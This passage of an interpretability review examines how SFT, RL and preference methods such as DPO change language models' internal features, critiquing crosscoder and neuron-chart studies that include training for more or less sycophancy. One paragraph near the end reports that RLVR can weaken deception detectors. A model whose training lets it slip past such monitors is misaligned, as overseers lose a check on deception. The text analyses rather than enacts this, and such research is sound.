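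This conclusion assumes that latents with the same number in different crosscoders correspond, but they needn't, as the paper acknowledges when it argues for a three-model crosscoder. The large overlap between SFT lists suggests that the numbering did carry over to some extent, perhaps because the crosscoders started from the same initial weights. But few latents are strongly specific to the RL model, so most of its top 50 may be nearly tied with many others. A small change in their decoders would then be enough to replace most of the list.

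### Did reinforcement learning strengthen features the base model had?

The same study includes a causal test. For five multiple-choice benchmarks outside math, Shi and colleagues collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. At the last token of each question, they measured how much more active each latent was in the RL model. A latent qualified on a benchmark if its increase was at least 20 percent of the largest increase on that benchmark. They kept the latents that qualified on all five, which were 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

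Setting these latents to zero made the RL models fail on 14 to 46 percent of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Setting them to a high value made the base models answer 13 to 56 percent correctly. The latents also affected performance on two benchmarks that weren't used to select them. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, zeroing them made the RL models fail on about 24 percent of the questions, and amplifying them made the base models answer about the same share correctly. Shi and colleagues infer that the base model already has the knowledge and that reinforcement learning strengthens the features that bring it into use.

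That would fit the hypothesis well, but the choice of questions makes the test easy to pass. The base model starts with every answer wrong and the RL model with every answer right, so any disturbance that changes some answers can only help the base model and hurt the RL model. If a model moves from a wrong option to one of three others at random, it will be right a third of the time. Several of the gains are close to that, such as 33 percent for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The 56 percent gain for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ is harder to explain this way. Shi and colleagues don't report what happens when they amplify the same number of random latents, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the ones they chose.

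It is also unclear what the latents represent. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so Qwen3-4B-Base's score of 20.1 percent is about what guessing would give. Reinforcement learning raised it to 50.5 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B started at 77.6 percent and didn't improve. A simple explanation is that the smaller model had trouble with the question format and training on math happened to fix this. If so, the shared latents might help a model choose among listed options, which would be useful on all seven benchmarks without being a general mechanism for reasoning.

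### Following one behavior through training

A crosscoder surveys thousands of features regardless of what they do. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead studied two undesirable behaviors in 23 base and chat models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The behaviors were sycophancy and repetition, in which a model gets stuck writing the same words over and over.

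For each model and behavior, they trained a classifier to pick out the neurons whose values predict the behavior, much as Gao and colleagues found H-neurons. The classifiers selected 20 to 61 neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. They then found the main directions in which these neurons' values vary, and they call the space spanned by those directions the behavior's chart.

They describe the behavior's probability with a simple approximation:

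p = σ(β · z + τ)

Here z is the model's position within the chart, β determines how strongly that position affects the behavior, and τ sets a threshold. Training can produce the same change in behavior in three ways. Suppose the chart is a single direction across two neurons, (0.8, 0.6), and both neurons have an activation of 1. Then z is 1.4. With β = 2 and τ = −1.8, the probability of the behavior is 73 percent. Training could reduce it to about 40 percent by halving both activations, by halving β, or by rotating the chart to (0.96, −0.28). Wang and colleagues call the first two changes reweighting and the third rewriting.

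They built two versions of each chart. The activation version uses the neurons' values, averaged over the tokens where the behavior occurs. The contribution version uses the same measure as the H-neuron study, the relative length of the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. The two measures can differ considerably. A neuron with an activation of 5 and output weights of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.05, while one with an activation of 0.5 and output weights of length 2 adds a vector of length 1. The paper first defines contribution with a sign, which shows whether a neuron supports the MLP's output or cancels part of it, but the experiments used only the lengths, so they lost that information.

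To compare a chart before and after training, Wang and colleagues use the projector overlap:

S = (1/r) · Σ cos²θᵢ

The sum runs over the r angles between matching directions of the two charts. The overlap ranges from 0 for charts at right angles to 1 for identical charts. The two directions in the example have a cosine of 0.6, so their overlap is 0.36.

All the training experiments started from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. For each behavior, the researchers trained some models to show more of it and others to show less, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. They describe DPO as reward optimization and label it RL in some figures, but every such run used DPO, according to an appendix. The last column gives the probability that the final model assigns to examples of the behavior.

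| Behavior | Training | Aim | Overlap with base | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | More | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Repetition | SFT | Less | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Repetition | DPO | More | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Repetition | DPO | Less | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Repetition | SFT, then DPO | More | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Repetition | SFT, then DPO | Less | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | More | 0.77 | 0.89 |
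| Sycophancy | SFT | Less | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | More | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | Less | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Sycophancy | SFT, then DPO | More | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Sycophancy | SFT, then DPO | Less | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The average overlap is 0.94 for DPO alone and 0.75 for SFT alone. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behavior, while reward optimization mostly reweights it.

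### Did DPO preserve the chart, or just do very little?

The last column of the table suggests another explanation, which is that DPO may have left the charts nearly unchanged because it hardly changed the behaviors. The two SFT models trained for more and less sycophancy ended up 0.44 apart, while the two DPO models ended up only 0.03 apart. For repetition, DPO's effect on generated text was slightly the opposite of what was intended. The model trained to repeat itself had a repetition rate of 0.40, and the one trained not to had a rate of 0.43.

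The checkpoints from the sycophancy runs support this. After six steps of DPO, the two models had the same overlap with the base model (0.9498) and the same probability of sycophancy (0.3550), although they were trained in opposite directions. The most likely reason is that neither had changed much yet, in which case most of the 0.05 shortfall from full overlap comes from the measurement. By step 60, both overlaps were about 0.94, so DPO itself may have moved the chart by only about 0.01.

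DPO substantially changed a behavior in one case, when it followed SFT in the runs against repetition. The probability fell from 0.92 to 0.60, and the overlap with the base model fell from 0.71 to 0.60. This counts against the idea that DPO works mainly by reweighting, though a single case doesn't show that DPO always lowers the overlap when it has a large effect. In the run toward more sycophancy, adding DPO after SFT raised the model's perplexity on truthful answers from about 12 to 1,485, which means it became extremely bad at predicting them. That is more than a moderate shift in preference.

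SFT may also have changed less than the word "rewriting" suggests. Wang and colleagues compared how well the base model's chart and the trained model's own chart separated examples of the behavior from other examples. After SFT, the base model's chart did 81 to 97 percent as well as the trained model's. Much of what distinguished the behavior in the base model therefore still distinguished it after SFT.

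Another problem with the repetition figures is that the overlap mostly depends on which neurons the classifier selected. The paper also reports a distance between charts, from which we can work out how many dimensions each comparison used. The DPO comparisons used 25, although nine were enough to capture 90 percent of the variance in the base model. Since the base model had only 26 selected neurons, a 25-dimensional chart fills almost the whole space of those neurons. The reported figures fit this explanation, because an overlap of 0.96 is 24 out of 25, and 24 angles of zero and one right angle would give the reported average of 3.59 degrees.

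On the same reading, SFT's overlap of 0.69 means the classifier replaced about seven of 24 neurons. As with hallucination neurons, a classifier can swap one neuron for a near duplicate even if neither has changed its role. The sycophancy comparisons are more informative because they used 28 or 29 dimensions among 92 neurons. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.32, well below the SFT models' 0.77 and 0.80.

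Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding a chart preserved doesn't show what did change. They measured how strongly the models' states occupied each chart and how much behavior responded to interventions, but the results varied with the condition and the estimator. The evidence for a smaller movement under DPO is therefore clearer than the evidence that reweighting is the mechanism.

### Base and instruct pairs, and models from different families

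Comparing the 23 released models matters more for matching across models. Their neurons have no common numbering, so Wang and colleagues ran the models on the same examples and used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of one model's chart coordinates and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as highly as possible, then finds further such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The table gives the average correlation over all the pairs of sums, for sycophancy only.

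| Models compared | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its own instruct version | 0.754 | 0.798 |
| Models within a family | 0.627 | 0.677 |
| Models from different families | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| All models, with randomly chosen neurons | 0.222 | 0.233 |

Base models and their instruct versions are the most alike on both measures, which agrees with the evidence that much of a base model's structure survives post-training. Like the earlier comparisons, this one doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of reward optimization. It also doesn't rule out that a chart has moved, because canonical correlation allows any linear remixing of the coordinates. If post-training rotated a chart without losing information, the correlation would remain perfect while the projector overlap fell.

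Correlations are 0.147 higher within families than between them for activations, but only 0.038 higher for contributions. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons by their activations, so their method may be sensitive to differences that matter less for what the MLPs write to the residual stream. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlations describe weighted sums of selected neurons and cover one behavior, which may not represent others.

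The random neurons are also a weak control. In every model, the classifiers use neurons selected because they separate the same sycophantic examples from the same truthful ones. For any two sets of neurons that do this well, at least one combination of neurons from one set will correlate strongly with a combination from the other, even if the models detect sycophancy in different ways. Comparing the models on only the sycophantic examples would remove the part of the correlation that comes from the shared labels.

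### Preference methods also differ from each other

If reward optimization had one typical effect on features, different methods should all produce it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. All three were already chat models, so the study measures the effect of further preference training and has no SFT model for comparison.

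The researchers measured how easily a linear classifier could tell preferred responses from rejected ones using the last token's activations. They also trained crosscoders to compare each model before and after training.

| Method | How it trains | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning on a reward, the usual algorithm for RLHF | Largely kept the features |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt | Made preferences easier to read |
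| DPO | Pairs of responses, with a frozen reference model | Rotated shared features |
| SimPO | Pairs of responses, without a reference model | Largely kept the features |
| ORPO | SFT with an added preference term | Weakened shared features |
| KTO | Single responses labeled good or bad | Made preferences easiest to read |

With every method, most features remained shared with the starting model. But DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in the Llama and Qwen models, and after DPO, more of the shared latents had decoders that pointed in a different direction than before training. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that DPO barely changed the chart. Both results could be right, since Wang and colleagues followed a few dozen neurons for a single behavior, while the other study examined a whole dictionary in chat models. Still, we can't assume that DPO generally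 preserves a model's features.

ORPO's effect may not support the original hypothesis, even though ORPO is the only one of the six methods whose loss includes SFT. ORPO also damaged the Llama model, whose average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41. The weaker features could be a symptom of this damage, and SmolLM3 didn't show the same loss of activation after ORPO.

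SimPO and DPO learned from the same fixed set of responses but affected features differently, so the source of the responses can't fully explain how a training method changes features. The difference might come from their loss functions or from the settings used for each. Sinha and colleagues suggest that PPO and SimPO preserve features because they improve the model iteratively, but that explanation doesn't work for SimPO, because its set of responses was fixed.

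The experiment provides limited evidence about neurons because the researchers applied low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, only to the attention layers. The weights of every MLP neuron therefore stayed the same, and a neuron's activation could change only because its input did. The researchers also trained their sparse autoencoders on just 200,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what Kissane and colleagues used for Mistral, so the findings about single latents are less reliable than the comparison of linear classifiers.

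### Is the difference due to the objective?

SFT and reward optimization usually differ in several ways besides their objectives. Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT, 50 times the 0.000001 they used for reinforcement learning. With an Adam-type optimizer, the usual choice, a single update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient.

We can use the batch sizes and learning rates to estimate how far each method could move a weight. One pass over 47,000 problems in batches of 128 gives about 367 updates for SFT. Reinforcement learning split each batch in two, which gives about 734 updates. If every update pushed a weight in the same direction at the full learning rate, SFT could move it by 0.018 and reinforcement learning by 0.0007. These are only rough limits, because real updates partly cancel out and the learning rate may change during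 training. But the limits differ by a factor of 25, so SFT could produce more features that look new even if both objectives had the same effect per unit of weight movement.

The amount of data doesn't explain the result as easily. The RL model trained on eight responses per problem, or about 376,000 in total, while the SFT model presumably had one solution per problem. If the number of responses mattered most, the RL model should have changed more. But the responses provide different amounts of information, because SFT specifies every token of a long solution, while RL gives each response a single score for its final answer.

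The source of the training text also differed. The SFT model learned to imitate Qwen3-32B, including its vocabulary and the way it lays out a solution, while the RL model learned from its own attempts. A new feature in the SFT model could therefore come from the teacher's style, and SFT on text closer to the model's own might not produce it. A researcher could test this by having the base model write many solutions and using the correct ones for SFT. If most of the SFT-specific features disappeared, the source of the text would be the likelier cause, and if they remained at a matched learning rate, the training objective would be.

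Comparing models whose behavior has changed by the same amount would also help. For sycophancy, a researcher could stop SFT once it has changed the behavior as much as DPO does, or run DPO longer until it matches SFT. Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout training, so part of this comparison may be possible without training new models.

The existing results may still describe what typically happens in practice, even if they don't establish that the objective causes the differences. Developers tend to use a smaller learning rate for reinforcement learning than for SFT, and SFT often uses another model's text.

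### How much of the evidence is about RLHF?

Very little of the evidence concerns RLHF itself, although "reward optimization" might suggest otherwise.

| Study | Method | Source of the reward or preference | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GRPO | Known answers to math problems | Two base models and one chat model |
| Wang and colleagues | DPO | Pairs with and without the target behavior | One base model, with or without SFT |
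| Sinha and colleagues | PPO, GRPO and four others | Ratings by an AI model | Three chat models |

Only the PPO runs use the standard algorithm for RLHF, and their preference data came from an AI model. These runs largely preserved the features, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also changed MT-Bench scores by at most 0.1 points in each of the three models, so we can't rule out that the training was too light to change the features more.

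Results for RLVR may not hold for RLHF. When a program checks only whether a math answer is correct, tone, length and politeness don't affect the reward, so training doesn't directly push the model to change features for them. A reward model trained on human judgments can give scores that depend on all of these, and on whether the assistant refuses a request. RLHF could therefore affect features that are active in almost every conversation. But RLHF also often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which should keep the changes smaller. Shi and colleagues turned this penalty off in their RLVR training.

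Sinha and colleagues cite *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) as evidence that RLVR itself can shift a model's internal states in ways that weaken deception detectors, even when the model's behavior seems to have improved. This shift could come solely from the model using its existing features differently, but anyone relying on those detectors would still have to retrain them.

Some chat models in the earlier comparisons, such as those based on Llama-2, were trained using RLHF with human judgments, but only after SFT. The most direct test would compare the same model immediately before and after RLHF, using the methods researchers now use on whole chat models. Olmo 3's training stages are documented, so it would allow this test for DPO and RLVR. It wouldn't settle the question for RLHF, because its preference pairs don't come from human judgments.
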